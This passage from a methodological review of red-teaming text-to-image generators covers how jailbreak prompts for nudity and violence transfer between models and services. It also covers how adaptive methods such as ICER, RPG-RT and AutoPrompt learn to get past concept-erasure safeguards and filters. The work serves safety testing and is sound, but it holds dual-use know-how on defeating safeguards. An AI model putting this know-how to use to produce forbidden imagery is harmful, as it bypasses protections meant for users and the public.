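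*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such classifiers, recommends trying both an undefended model and a strongly defended one as sources, and says that inputs which fool several sources at once are more effective. P4D's results are consistent with this advice, since ESD was the hardest model to attack with ordinary prompts, and prompts found on it transferred best. The parallel is loose, however, because ESD's makers did not train it to resist attacks.

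*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) found that an attacker who picks a source model at random may do far worse than one who attacks the target directly with queries. It proposes choosing the source after a few queries to the target. A model-agnostic test can't do this because the target is not yet known, but the tester can fix several sources in advance and report the result for each one, not only the best.

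Transfer rates can also depend on the inputs an attack starts from. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that about half of its source images fooled at least one classifier after the researchers added noise not designed to fool anything. These fragile images also had unusually high transfer rates. Some prompts are probably fragile in the same way, and a test set full of them would make any search method look good. The tester can check for this by making random changes to the starting prompts and reporting results separately for those that succeed without a search.

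A good average transfer rate may not show whether any one prompt will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that very few images had an average expected transfer rate of 0.8 or more, and concluded that it is difficult to predict which individual images will transfer. This is a reason to build a prepared test from many different prompts rather than a few that did well on the source model.

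### From open models to online services

Chin and colleagues tested Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL using only P4D-K prompts that had already succeeded on all four safeguarded models. They group SDXL with the closed services, although its weights are public. The three percentages they report are consistent with a set of 114 prompts.

| Model or service | Reported rate | Implied count | 95% interval |
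|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 56.14% | 64 of 114 | 47% to 65% |
| Midjourney | 30.70% | 35 of 114 | 23% to 40% |
| DALL·E 3 | 8.77% | 10 of 114 | 5% to 15% |

The intervals don't overlap, so the order of the three is fairly secure for these prompts. The appendix figures suggest a slightly larger set, since 31.93% of 384 P4D-K prompts is about 123. The paper doesn't account for the other nine, but they don't change the overall result. DALL·E 3's rate would be 8% if all nine had failed and 15% if all had succeeded.

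How the prompts were selected matters more. Chin and colleagues ran 886 P4D-K searches across the four safeguarded models, which at 20 to 30 minutes each would take roughly 300 to 440 hours. The searches produced 384 successful prompts, and Chin and colleagues sent only those that worked on all four models to the services. The 10 successes on DALL·E 3 are 8.77% of the selected prompts but about 1% of the searches. Nobody tested the remaining prompts on DALL·E 3, so their success rate there is unknown, but it would probably be lower.

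Selecting prompts this way is a sensible use of a limited number of queries in a model-agnostic test. The result then reflects what a determined attacker with four open models and plenty of computing time could achieve, not how often a typical prompt works.

Chin and colleagues also did not report how the original prompts did on the three services, a comparison that would have taken little extra work. SDXL does not necessarily block the same wording as ESD or SLD, so some of the originals might have worked there as well as the P4D versions. Without that figure, we can't tell how much the search contributed to the 56.14%.

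DALL·E 3 refused some prompts, and most of the images it did return contained no nudity. The paper doesn't give separate totals for refusals and images without nudity, so it's unclear how much of the protection came from refusals.

These figures don't show whether P4D or Ring-A-Bell transfers better, because the two studies used very different sets of prompts. P4D's 8.77% on DALL·E 3 is about 13 times the 0.7% that Cao and colleagues found for Ring-A-Bell. But the P4D figure counts 114 different prompts that had each succeeded against four models, while Cao and colleagues used only ten prompts.

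### MMP-Attack: a test with cars, dogs and birds

Researchers can use prompts about harmless objects to test transfer between generators with different text encoders. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMP-Attack, which adds four words to a prompt so that the generator draws a different object, such as a bird instead of a car. The method uses CLIP, without running the generator, to find words that bring the prompt's encoding close to those of both a sentence naming the new object and a picture of it.

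Yang, Bai and colleagues used cars, dogs, people, birds and knives in the experiment. They replaced each object with each of the other four, which gives 20 pairs, and generated 100 images for every pair. An image counted as a success only if an object detector found the new object and not the original.

The two generators were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which use different versions of CLIP. The table compares words computed using the target's own encoder to words computed for the other generator.

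| Images made by | Words from its own encoder | Words from the other model's encoder | Four random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 81.8% | 66.8% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 86.4% | 50.4% | 0.6% |

Using the wrong encoder lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points on version 1.4 and 36 on version 2.1, but the words still worked far more often than random ones. This is encouraging for a tester who has to guess the target's encoder. However, both encoders are versions of CLIP, so the result doesn't show how well the words would transfer to a generator that uses T5 or a large language model as its encoder.

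How the words were computed mattered at least as much as which encoder was used. Yang, Bai and colleagues adapted MMA-Diffusion to the same task and gave it each target's own encoder, but it reached only 43.2% on version 1.4 and 29.9% on version 2.1. MMP-Attack did better even with an encoder that was not the target's. The comparison may favor MMP-Attack, because its inventors ran it and had to adapt MMA-Diffusion to a task it was not built for.

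Measured transfer also depends on the scoring rule. When words from version 1.4 were used on version 2.1, the original object disappeared from 72.3% of the images, but only 50.4% also showed the new one. Counting any disappearance as a success would have made transfer look much better.

These figures are not transfer rates in the sense used in the first table, because they count every image, including those for words that did badly on their source. Dividing 50.4% by 81.8% gives 62%, but this is a ratio of two success rates, not the share of successful prompts that carried over. The images also come from only 20 sets of words per source. Treating each set as a single observation gives an interval around the 50.4% as wide as 30% to 70%, so the difference between the two directions could be due to chance.

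The same paper uses "universality" for another kind of transfer, in which words computed for one prompt also work when added to a different prompt on the same generator. In one case they worked on 99% of images. Such figures don't measure how well the words work on other generators. For DALL·E 3 and another commercial service, the paper shows successful images but gives no success rates, and a few chosen successes could come from a weak method or a strong one.

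### Results on newer generators

More recent studies have found some transfer on newer models and services:

- *AutoPrompt* (2025) reports that prompts found on three other safeguarded models succeeded on SLD-Max between 59% and 77% of the time.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, reran prompts made for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, where success fell from 75% to 50% and 43% for sexual content but stayed near 90% for violence.
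- Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GenBreak*, sent 100 randomly chosen nudity prompts to each of three hosted services, with one try per prompt, and recorded success rates of 70%, 30% and 47%.
- Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TY=>0*, included transfer in their tests of four commercial models, among them GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, but studied harmful text inside pictures and not harmful scenes.

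These methods can't be ranked fairly by their percentages, because *AutoPrompt* counts only prompts that succeeded on their source model, while the 50% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 43% for FLUX include prompts that had failed on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Those two figures also depend on how the images were scored. They come from a multimodal language model, whereas an image classifier gave 47% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 51% for FLUX, which reverses their order.

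The three hosted services received a random sample of prompts, so their results are a better guide to the method's typical output than P4D's 114 selected prompts are. With 100 prompts per service, the interval for the 30% result runs from 22% to 40%. However, the sample was drawn only from prompts that one method produced, and ordinary users might write quite different requests.

These studies give good evidence that prompts can work on models other than the one they were made for, but they don't support a single expected transfer rate for an unknown service. Even for one harm category and one set of prompts, the rate differed sixfold between SDXL and DALL·E 3.

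### A checklist for reading a transfer claim

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. The table below lists questions meant to catch such problems in claims about transfer. Its last column answers them for P4D's result on Midjourney.

| Question | Why it matters | P4D on Midjourney, 30.70% |
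|---|---|---|
| What is the denominator? | A rate among successful prompts can be several times the rate among all prompts tried | Apparently 114 prompts, of which 35 succeeded |
| How did the researchers select the prompts? | Prompts that have beaten several models will usually do better on the next | They used only prompts that had beaten all four safeguarded models |
| What are the source and the target? | Transfer from a hard model to an easy one can be far higher than the reverse | Four safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion, then a service outside that family |
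| Did the prompts stay the same? | Changing them after a refusal makes the test adaptive | The paper mentions no changes |
| How many images did each prompt get? | More tries give a higher rate | Three in the main tests, with no separate number for the services |
| What counts as a success? | Different detectors can reverse the order of two models | In the main tests, a NudeNet score above 0.45, with people checking flagged images |
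| How did plain or randomly changed prompts do? | Without this figure, nobody can tell what the search added | The paper gives no such result for Midjourney |
| Are blocked requests separate from safe images? | A filter may be hiding a generator that still produces the concept | No, the paper gives only the success rate |
| How wide is the interval? | Small samples can't support fine distinctions | 23% to 40% |
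| When did the test take place, and are the prompts public? | Services change, and developers can train against published prompts | Around March 2024, and Chin and colleagues have published the prompts |

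## Why prompts transfer to some models and fail on others

A prompt made for one generator may work on another because the two share a text encoder, a base model, training data or a type of safeguard. It may also work because its meaning is clear enough for any capable model. The causes are hard to separate, since models that share one of these features usually share several. ESD and SLD, for example, both start from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they have the same encoder and original training data.

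### CLIP, T5 and the direction of a concept

The most detailed explanation concerns the text encoder. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines why tests that worked on Stable Diffusion did poorly on FLUX.1 [dev], an open model that preceded FLUX.2.

CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to place each caption's encoding near that of its matching picture and away from the others, so words for things that look alike end up close together. T5 learned from text alone, and its encoding of a word depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. Ring-A-Bell finds a direction for a concept by subtracting the encodings of paired sentences. Jiang and colleagues argue that the method works with CLIP but fails with T5 because the direction corresponds to particular words only in CLIP.

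To check, they computed the direction with each encoder, using 50 sentence pairs for nudity from Ring-A-Bell, and looked for the five closest words in each vocabulary. Among CLIP's 49,408 entries, the closest were five words for undressed or partly dressed people. Among T5's 32,100, they were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline".

The contrast is striking, but the check covers one concept and compares the direction only with single words. T5 was trained on connected text, so a direction with no sensible nearest word might still change the generated image when added to a whole sentence. Jiang and colleagues could have tested this by giving FLUX the shifted encoding, but they don't report doing so.

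Another of their experiments supports the explanation less than they suggest. When they shuffled the words of a prompt about a red car on a mountain highway, FLUX still drew the car, the mountain and the highway. They take this to mean that T5 encodes the overall meaning of a sentence. But a shuffled sentence has little overall meaning left, so FLUX could equally have drawn these things from the individual words.

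FLUX.1 also contains the CLIP encoder that Ring-A-Bell used, ViT-L/14. In FLUX.1, CLIP supplies only a summary of the whole prompt, while T5 encodes each token in detail. Jiang and colleagues found that adjusting the CLIP part had a negligible effect on the images. A tester therefore needs to know what CLIP does in a model before counting it as a matching encoder. The comparison with T5 doesn't apply directly to FLUX.2, which uses a language model as its encoder.

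### Ring-A-Bell on FLUX

Jiang and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell on FLUX.1 [dev] and on versions from which they had erased nudity or violence. They used 109 nudity prompts and 235 violence prompts from I2P. The table gives success rates in per cent for the unprotected model and five of the seven erased versions, which include ESD at two strengths.

| Model | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
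|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected FLUX.1 | 44.04 | 40.36 | 65.53 | 75.74 |
| ESD, strength 1 | 21.10 | 11.01 | 54.89 | 66.80 |
| ESD, strength 3 | 14.67 | 18.34 | 58.72 | 68.93 |
| EraseAnything | 29.35 | 29.35 | 53.19 | 51.48 |
| MACE | 30.27 | 32.11 | 53.61 | 54.89 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.09 | 11.92 | 48.51 | 50.21 |

For nudity, the computed prompts did no better than the originals even without a safeguard. Of the 109 computed prompts, 44 succeeded, compared with 48 of the originals. On Stable Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell had raised the success rate from 53% to 94%. The nudity results therefore fit the encoder explanation.

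In the violence tests, successes rose from 154 to 178 of 235 on the unprotected model, and they also rose on six of the seven erased models. Jiang and colleagues write that Ring-A-Bell fails to produce effective attacks on FLUX, but their figures support this only for nudity. They also don't specify whether the prompts in this experiment came from CLIP or T5. The experiment measures transfer between encoders if they came from CLIP, but how well the method works with a different encoder if they came from T5.

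Erased models with low nudity scores could still be unsafe. Jiang and colleagues also built a test specifically for FLUX that requires access to the model's weights. Depending on the erasure method, it succeeded on 72% to 99% of the nudity prompts and 73% to 90% of the violence prompts. Against ConceptPrune, the tailored test had 79 successes, compared with 13 for Ring-A-Bell. A tester with only the Ring-A-Bell score could have concluded that nudity was almost gone from that model. The tailored test shows that nudity was still recoverable, but not that a customer could produce it by typing prompts.

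A similar comparison used 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style on three erased models. An image counted as a success if a classifier placed Van Gogh among its three most likely artists. Three settings of Ring-A-Bell combined succeeded on 18%, 6% and 0% of the prompts on the three models, while the tailored test succeeded on 68%, 22% and 28%. Ring-A-Bell has no Van Gogh result on unprotected FLUX, so its low figures could mean either that the erasure blocked the style or that the prompts would not have produced it even without erasure.

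### Evidence against the encoder explanation

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, got a very different result while testing a new safeguard. They ran published Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts on two models without that safeguard. The prompts succeeded 92.04% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different CLIP encoder from version 1.4, and 96.43% of the time on FLUX.1. I2P prompts for sexual content, which people wrote, succeeded only 60.26% and 64.55% of the time on the same models. The higher success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts on FLUX.1 suggests that their content does influence the model's output.

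The number of images made per prompt may explain part of the gap between 40% and 96%. Qi and colleagues made three per prompt in other tests of generators. If they did so here, a rate of 40% per image would give nearly 80% per prompt. The two teams also used different sets of prompts, and both had something to gain from their result. Jiang and colleagues were proposing a replacement for older attacks, and a high starting rate makes the safeguard of Qi and colleagues look more useful.

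The *SafeGuider* experiments with text filters suggest another reason. Microsoft's Azure filter let through only 2% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, and OpenAI's let through 26%. For P4D prompts, the figures were 35% and 70%. These filters classify the text without using the generator's encoder, so most of the Ring-A-Bell prompts probably contain recognisably sexual words or fragments, although the filters may also react to garbled text. If the words are there, T5 could encode them too, and the prompts would work on FLUX whether or not the concept direction carried over to it.

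Sharing an encoder doesn't guarantee transfer either. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded on unprotected models 98.13% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 72.15% for FLUX.1 and 37.97% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Version 3.5 has the same CLIP encoder as version 1.4, plus a second CLIP encoder and T5. If sharing a CLIP encoder were decisive, the prompts should have succeeded more often on version 3.5 than on FLUX.1.

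The percentages imply that 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts were tested on version 1.4 and 79 on each of the two newer models, so only the newer models are directly comparable. Of those 79 prompts, 57 succeeded on FLUX and 30 on version 3.5. Prompts from MMA-Diffusion and P4D also did better on FLUX. The difference is therefore probably due to the generators, or to how the detector judges their pictures, and not only to how Ring-A-Bell computes its prompts.

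### Base models and training data

Models with a common base often fail on the same inputs. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) found that images altered to mislead Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 also easily misled version 2.1, but hardly affected Instruct-pix2pix, an image-editing model. The study attributes this to differences in architecture. Because it tested uploaded images, it is only indirect evidence about prompts.

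In *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) added five tokens to prompts about harmless objects to make the generator replace one object with another, such as a swan with a horse. Tokens made for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1 didn't work on the other version or on DALL·E 3.

The encoders of versions 1.4 and 2.1 differ in both size and training data, so the experiment by Shahgir and colleagues can't show which matters. They attribute the difference in results to training data, arguing that the two encoders have the same architecture and number of parameters. This is doubtful, because version 2.1 uses a larger encoder, which produces 1,024 numbers per token instead of 768.

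The words that MMP-Attack adds did transfer between the same two versions, possibly because they were much stronger to begin with. They succeeded more than 80% of the time on the model they came from, while the tokens of Shahgir and colleagues succeeded only 22% of the time on version 1.4 and 26% on version 2.1. When weak prompts don't transfer, a tester learns little about how similar the models are.

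The same kinds of swap did tend to be easy on both versions. On version 2.1, turning a horse into a swan succeeded in nine of ten attempts, but the reverse failed in all ten. Swaps did best when the model could reliably draw the new object from a plain request and the encodings favoured that direction. These swaps had an average success rate of 55% on version 1.4 and 60% on version 2.1, compared with 6% and 5% for swaps with neither advantage. A tester may therefore be able to predict which requests will be weak points on a related model, even if the exact wording has to change.

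Training data also affects whether a generator can draw the concept at all. But filtering that data doesn't always prevent transfer. Qi and colleagues recorded the 92% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered images.

A study of ordinary prompt-writing suggests that transfer also depends on how much the target differs from the source model. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tuned prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce better pictures, then tested them on other models. Its method's lead over rival methods was especially large on Stable Diffusion 3, which the paper attributes to the variety of its prompts.

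### Similar safeguards

A prompt that gets past one safeguard might also get past another that works the same way. Jiang and colleagues conclude that all the effective erasure methods on FLUX suppress a concept through the same internal mechanism, which would explain why a single tailored test did so well against all of them.

Results on older models show that prompts can transfer between dissimilar models. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (2024) tested prompts found on each of several safeguarded models against the others. Prompts found on AdvUnlearn were the most likely to work on every model, and 14% did so for nudity and 20% for violence. *AutoPrompt* also found that prompts made for AdvUnlearn transferred best, with success rates above 40% on three other models. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, while ESD and SLD don't. It is more likely that these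 prompts transfer because AdvUnlearn is hard to bypass, so the prompts that succeed against it are strong, as with the P4D prompts found on ESD.

How well prompts transfer also depends on the type of content. In the 2024 study, nudity prompts from other models transferred best to SLD-Max, where 45% to 53% worked, while violence prompts transferred best to ESD, where 40% to 63% worked. A tester can't assume that a safeguard that resists transferred prompts in one category will resist them in another.

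### Prompts that any capable model can read

Fluent prompts don't depend on an encoder's quirks. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) used ordinary sentences to generate pictures that a classifier would mislabel. Prompts developed on Midjourney or Stable Diffusion also worked on other generators, including DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The study suggests the effect comes from the meaning of certain words, which different models interpret similarly.

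Zhang and colleagues used metaphors to prompt models for forbidden content. The prompts succeeded less often on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and the researchers attributed this to differences in how well the models work out an implied meaning. In *TYPO* (2026), prompts developed on GPT-Image-2 to produce images containing harmful text succeeded more than 70% of the time on every other commercial generator tested.

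This is the most promising cause for someone preparing to test an unknown target, because it requires no guess about the encoder. But a fluent prompt tests something different from a computed one. If a generator draws Van Gogh's style because the prompt describes his brushwork clearly, the tester learns that the safeguard doesn't cover descriptions, but not whether unusual encodings can also revive the style.

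### Old test sets on new models

A high score can also mislead, as Farashah and colleagues found with TEA, their method for removing concepts. TEA retrains only the text encoder, so a prompt containing the unwanted concept gets nearly the same encoding as a matching prompt without it. They trained CLIP and T5 encoders this way for Stable Diffusion 3.5, then loaded them into FLUX.1 [dev] without further training.

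On FLUX, the success rate fell from 67.90% to 12.20% for MMA-Diffusion prompts and from 58.68% to 13.22% for P4D prompts, but only from 72.15% to 48.10% for Ring-A-Bell prompts. Farashah and colleagues checked the images before treating the smaller drop as a failure of erasure. They show examples in which NudeNet flagged clothed people because it reacted to bare skin on shoulders, midriffs and upper chests.

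They then scored the same images with LlavaGuard, a model that judges image safety.

| Prompts | NudeNet, before TEA | NudeNet, after TEA | LlavaGuard, before TEA | LlavaGuard, after TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |

After erasure, NudeNet flagged 38 of the 79 images generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts (48.10%), and LlavaGuard flagged 13 (16.46%). LlavaGuard therefore did not flag at least 25 of the 38 images that NudeNet did. The two detectors also gave different results for the unprotected model, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how NudeNet classifies FLUX images. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's sharper images and more realistic skin may trigger NudeNet more often.

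LlavaGuard also makes mistakes, and the researchers started using it after an unfavourable result for their own method. They report both sets of figures, but people didn't label all the images, so the true rate after erasure is uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues found another kind of false alarm on FLUX. An older attack often produced distorted pictures, and NudeNet still flagged many of them as nude. An old test set can therefore score too low on a new model because the prompts no longer work, or too high because the detector wrongly flags the new model's pictures. The two errors could also cancel out and give a plausible figure. A tester who reuses an old set has to measure the detector's error rates again on the new model's images.

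### Two readings of a low score

A low score can mean either that the safeguard worked or that the model couldn't interpret the prompts. Running the same prompts on the generator without its safeguard, with the same settings and detector, shows which explanation is correct.

Suppose a tester sends 100 computed prompts for Van Gogh's style to three safeguarded models and to the unsafeguarded version of each, and every prompt that succeeds on a safeguarded model also succeeds on its unsafeguarded version.

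| Model | Successes without the safeguard | Successes with the safeguard | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8 | The safeguard stopped 72 of 80 working prompts, or 90% |
| B | 10 | 8 | Most of the prompts never worked, and the safeguard stopped only 2 of the 10 that did |
| C | 80 | 75 | The prompts worked, and the safeguard did very little |

Models A and B both score 8%, but only A's score is evidence of a good safeguard. B's score is mostly evidence that the tester needs different prompts. Even the estimate that B's safeguard stops 20% of working prompts is very uncertain, because it is based on 10 prompts and has a 95% interval of 6% to 51%. The tester should report B as inconclusive, not as a pass.

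In tests of ESD on FLUX at strength 1, 21% of the original nudity prompts succeeded, compared with 11% when Ring-A-Bell was used. The computed prompts were therefore a worse test than the ones they replaced, and their result alone would have made the model look fairly safe.

A low score on the unsafeguarded version can have other causes. The tester can ask that version plainly for a harbour in Van Gogh's style. If it draws one, the computed prompts caused the low score. If it doesn't, the generator may never have learned the style. People should also check some of these images, in case the detector missed the style.

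Even a result like A's applies only to the kind of prompt tested. ConceptPrune stopped most of the Ring-A-Bell prompts but only about a quarter of the prompts in the tailored test.

### What to find out about the target

Before trusting a low score, the tester should find out which encoder guides the details of the picture, since a model's documentation may list several, as with FLUX.1. The tester should also check the tokenizer and the maximum prompt length. A string of word fragments from CLIP's vocabulary may split into quite different tokens under T5, and if a model cuts off long prompts, it may never process the end of the string.

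The tester should next find out what happens to a prompt before it reaches the encoder. If a language model rewrites requests, the tester should save the rewritten version wherever the service shows it, to check whether rewriting preserved the computed prompt.

On a closed service, the tester often can't get these details or an unsafeguarded version. As a partial substitute, the tester can use the same method to prepare prompts for a subject the service allows, such as a bicycle. If plain requests produce bicycles but the computed prompts don't, the service probably can't interpret prompts of that kind, or its rewriting removes their effect. A low score for the forbidden concept would then be weak evidence that the safeguard works. If the computed prompts do produce bicycles, the low score is better evidence but not proof, since the method may work for one concept and fail for another.

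## Adapting the test once the target can be queried

On a closed service, a tester often can't tell whether prepared prompts failed because the safeguards worked or because the generator couldn't interpret them. An adaptive tester can continue without knowing which. The tester uses each result, whether a refusal, a harmless picture or a forbidden one, to help write the next prompt, so the prompts gradually come to fit the target's actual safeguards.

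The tester can still prepare a good deal in advance, but now prepares a procedure or a store of experience rather than a list of prompts. This usually includes a language model to write the prompts, a rule for scoring the target's responses and a limit on the number of queries.

### Four ways to learn from the target

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* describes ICER, which keeps a store of earlier attempts. The store starts with three examples of short captions expanded into longer ones, none of which involves getting past a safeguard. A language model reads three examples from the store and rewrites a prompt that has failed. If the resulting picture is forbidden, or nearly so, and still resembles the picture from the original prompt, the rewrite is added to the store as an example for later attempts.

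The program chooses examples by Thompson sampling, which favours those that have worked without repeating them every time. It counts each example's successes, α, and failures, β, starting both counts at 1. It then draws a random number for each example from a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose average is α / (α + β), and uses the three examples with the highest draws. An example with α = 8 and β = 2 averages 0.8, while a new one averages 0.5 but still draws the higher number 20% of the time.

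ART looks for harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures, because ordinary users might type them by accident. Its inventors collected 15,607 such prompts in seven categories and used them to train two models. One looks at the target's picture and suggests a change, and the other rewrites the prompt. Detectors judge the prompts and pictures only after the last round. *ART* lists the method as model-agnostic because it needs no prior knowledge of the target, but it is adaptive by the definition used here.

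Cao and colleagues' method, RPG-RT, trains the language model itself. The model writes 30 versions of each prompt, and the program sorts the target's answers into refusals, harmless pictures and forbidden pictures. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of versions that did well. After ten rounds, it can rewrite new prompts without further training queries.

*AutoPrompt* trains a language model to add an ending to a harmless prompt. It scores each ending by how closely the target's picture resembles a collection of forbidden pictures and a list of forbidden words. It also penalises garbled text and banned words, which simple prompt filters would catch.

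| Method | Prepared beforehand | Feedback from the target | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICER | A language model, three neutral examples and an image detector | How forbidden the picture is, and whether it resembles the original one | About 10,000 prompts for nudity |
| ART | Two trained models, with keywords for seven categories | The picture, which one model turns into advice | One picture per round, for as many rounds as the tester chooses |
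| RPG-RT | A language model, an image detector and an unprotected generator | Refusal, harmless picture or forbidden picture, with a finer score for the pictures | 9,000 |
| AutoPrompt | Two copies of a language model, 50 forbidden pictures and a list of banned words | How closely the picture resembles forbidden pictures and words | 684 pictures for each training prompt, per pass |

The figures for ICER and AutoPrompt are calculated from their published settings. ICER ran for 2,000 steps with five rewrites per step, and each rewrite needed at least one image. RPG-RT's total of 9,000 queries is for 30 starting prompts. With the same settings, the 95 prompts in its main nudity test would need 28,500 queries.

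### Results against fixed prompts

Cao and colleagues compared RPG-RT with Ring-A-Bell using the same starting prompts for nudity and 30 images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images that counted as successes.

| Target | Ring-A-Bell | RPG-RT |
|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 44.88 | 41.15 |
| SLD-Strong | 72.46 | 76.95 |
| ESD | 31.05 | 62.91 |
| Negative prompt | 22.04 | 82.98 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.25 | 40.35 |
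| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a list of banned words | 0.74 | 80.98 |
| DALL·E 3 (10 starting prompts) | 0.67 | 31.33 |

Adapting the test made little difference on SLD, where the prepared prompts already worked well. It mattered most on targets that had stopped almost all of those prompts. AdvUnlearn would have looked nearly perfect from the Ring-A-Bell column alone.

The gap on ESD between Ring-A-Bell's prepared prompts and RPG-RT's adapted ones depends on how the tester counts success. If one forbidden image in 30 is enough for a prompt to succeed, Ring-A-Bell reaches 96.84% and RPG-RT 100%. Adapting made success on ESD quicker, but a user who kept retrying the prepared prompts would nearly always have succeeded too. On AdvUnlearn, Ring-A-Bell reaches only 6.32% by the same count and RPG-RT 100%, so repeating the prepared prompts could not have replaced adaptation.

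The ICER paper gives similar results for AdvUnlearn and for Receler, another removal method that trains against adversarial prompts. Of the 95 nudity prompts that Hsu and colleagues released, none succeeded on Receler and two on AdvUnlearn. ICER succeeded for 36.27% of its starting prompts on Receler and 17.60% on AdvUnlearn. The comparison is uneven. ICER's 466 starting prompts had failed on every model in the test, but ICER tried an average of about 21 rewrites of each. Together, these studies show that a safeguard can stop nearly all of a fixed set of prompts and still fail often against prompts adapted to it.

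ICER also worked on a harmless concept, bringing back Van Gogh's style on ESD for 58% of prompts, compared with 2% for prompts that PeZ computed without queries. On AdvUnlearn the figures were 10% and 0%.

*AutoPrompt* reports the largest gap on ESD, with 61.5% for its own nudity prompts and 2% for Ring-A-Bell. However, a filter first rejected any prompt containing a listed word. Ring-A-Bell isn't designed to avoid such words, so the 2% is weak evidence of whether ESD had removed the concept.

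An adaptive method also needs a control that does everything except adapt. As the control for AutoPrompt, the researchers added one fixed phrase to every prompt and ran no search.

| Target | Fixed phrase only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32% | 61.5% |
| SLD-Max | 6.5% | 70.5% |
| Receler | 30.5% | 36.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.5% | 30.5% |

The fixed phrase accounts for most of the success on Receler, and a tester could have included it in a prepared test set with no extra effort. On SLD-Max, nearly all the success came from adapting the test.

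ICER's store of experience helps, but some of the full method's advantage over the control comes from extra attempts. The control, which used three fixed, handwritten examples, had a success rate of 15.24% on ESD, compared with 48.71% for the full method. The control's figure appears to come from one pass through the starting prompts, while the full method made more than four. With a single pass each, the rates were 15.24% and 24.25%.

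Having a store of examples matters more than how they are chosen from it. Choosing them at random gave 43.35% on ESD, about five percentage points below Thompson sampling.

### When feedback rewards the wrong thing

SneakyPrompt, an adaptive method from 2023, replaces sensitive words in a prompt and learns from whether a safety filter lets the result through. It did worse than prepared prompts in a comparison by Hsu and colleagues. The table shows success rates for nudity in per cent, with the unchanged I2P prompts for reference.

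| Safeguard | Original prompts | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.63 | 12.63 | 35.79 |
| SLD-Max | 2.11 | 3.16 | 42.11 |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63 | 7.37 | 61.05 |
| SLD-Medium | 30.53 | 27.37 | 91.58 |

On ESD, SneakyPrompt did no better than the unmodified prompts. Hsu and colleagues explain that it was built to get past filters. A concept-removal model often generates a harmless image from a risky prompt, and the filter passes it. SneakyPrompt counts this as a success and stops, even though the image lacks the forbidden concept.

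Hsu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but Cao and colleagues later found the same order on ESD, with 8.46% for SneakyPrompt and 31.05% for Ring-A-Bell. When the safeguard was a text classifier, and getting past it was the main obstacle, the order reversed, with 43.12% for SneakyPrompt and 1.02% for Ring-A-Bell.

The ICER paper appears to contradict the result for removal methods. On ESD, it reports 14.59% for SneakyPrompt and 11.58% for Ring-A-Bell. On SLD-Max, it reports 47% and 26.32%, respectively. Its scoring rule counts a forbidden picture only if it also resembles the picture from the original prompt. This probably favours SneakyPrompt, whose search rewards pictures that match the request, over Ring-A-Bell, which often changes the scene. The two methods also started from different prompts, and the gap on ESD is small enough to be chance.

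Adaptation therefore helps only if the feedback measures the harm the tester wants to find. RPG-RT avoids SneakyPrompt's mistake by not ranking a harmless picture above a refusal. A refusal gives the tester no picture, but the prompt may have been close to producing a forbidden one.

Other goals in the score can also change the success rate. RPG-RT rewards pictures that resemble those from the original prompt, and the tester sets the weight of this reward. On Stable Diffusion with its built-in image filter, raising the weight from 1 to 3 lowered the success rate from 77.72% to 23.05%.

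Using the same detector to guide an attack and count its successes can inflate the score, even if the feedback is about the right harm. This may have happened with Gemma in the attack by Ma and colleagues. ICER has the same weakness, since its detectors both guide the search and judge the final images.

### Comparability, repeatability and cost

An adaptive test gives each target different prompts, so the tester can no longer attribute a difference in scores to the safeguards alone. Cao and colleagues showed that prompts specialised for one target can work poorly on another. A language model trained on SLD-Strong succeeded 76.95% of the time on that target, but only 4.00% of the time on Stable Diffusion with its image filter. Ring-A-Bell, without any training, succeeded 3.01% of the time on that filter. A model trained on the filter succeeded 23.82% of the time on SLD-Strong, far below the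 72.46% for Ring-A-Bell's prepared prompts.

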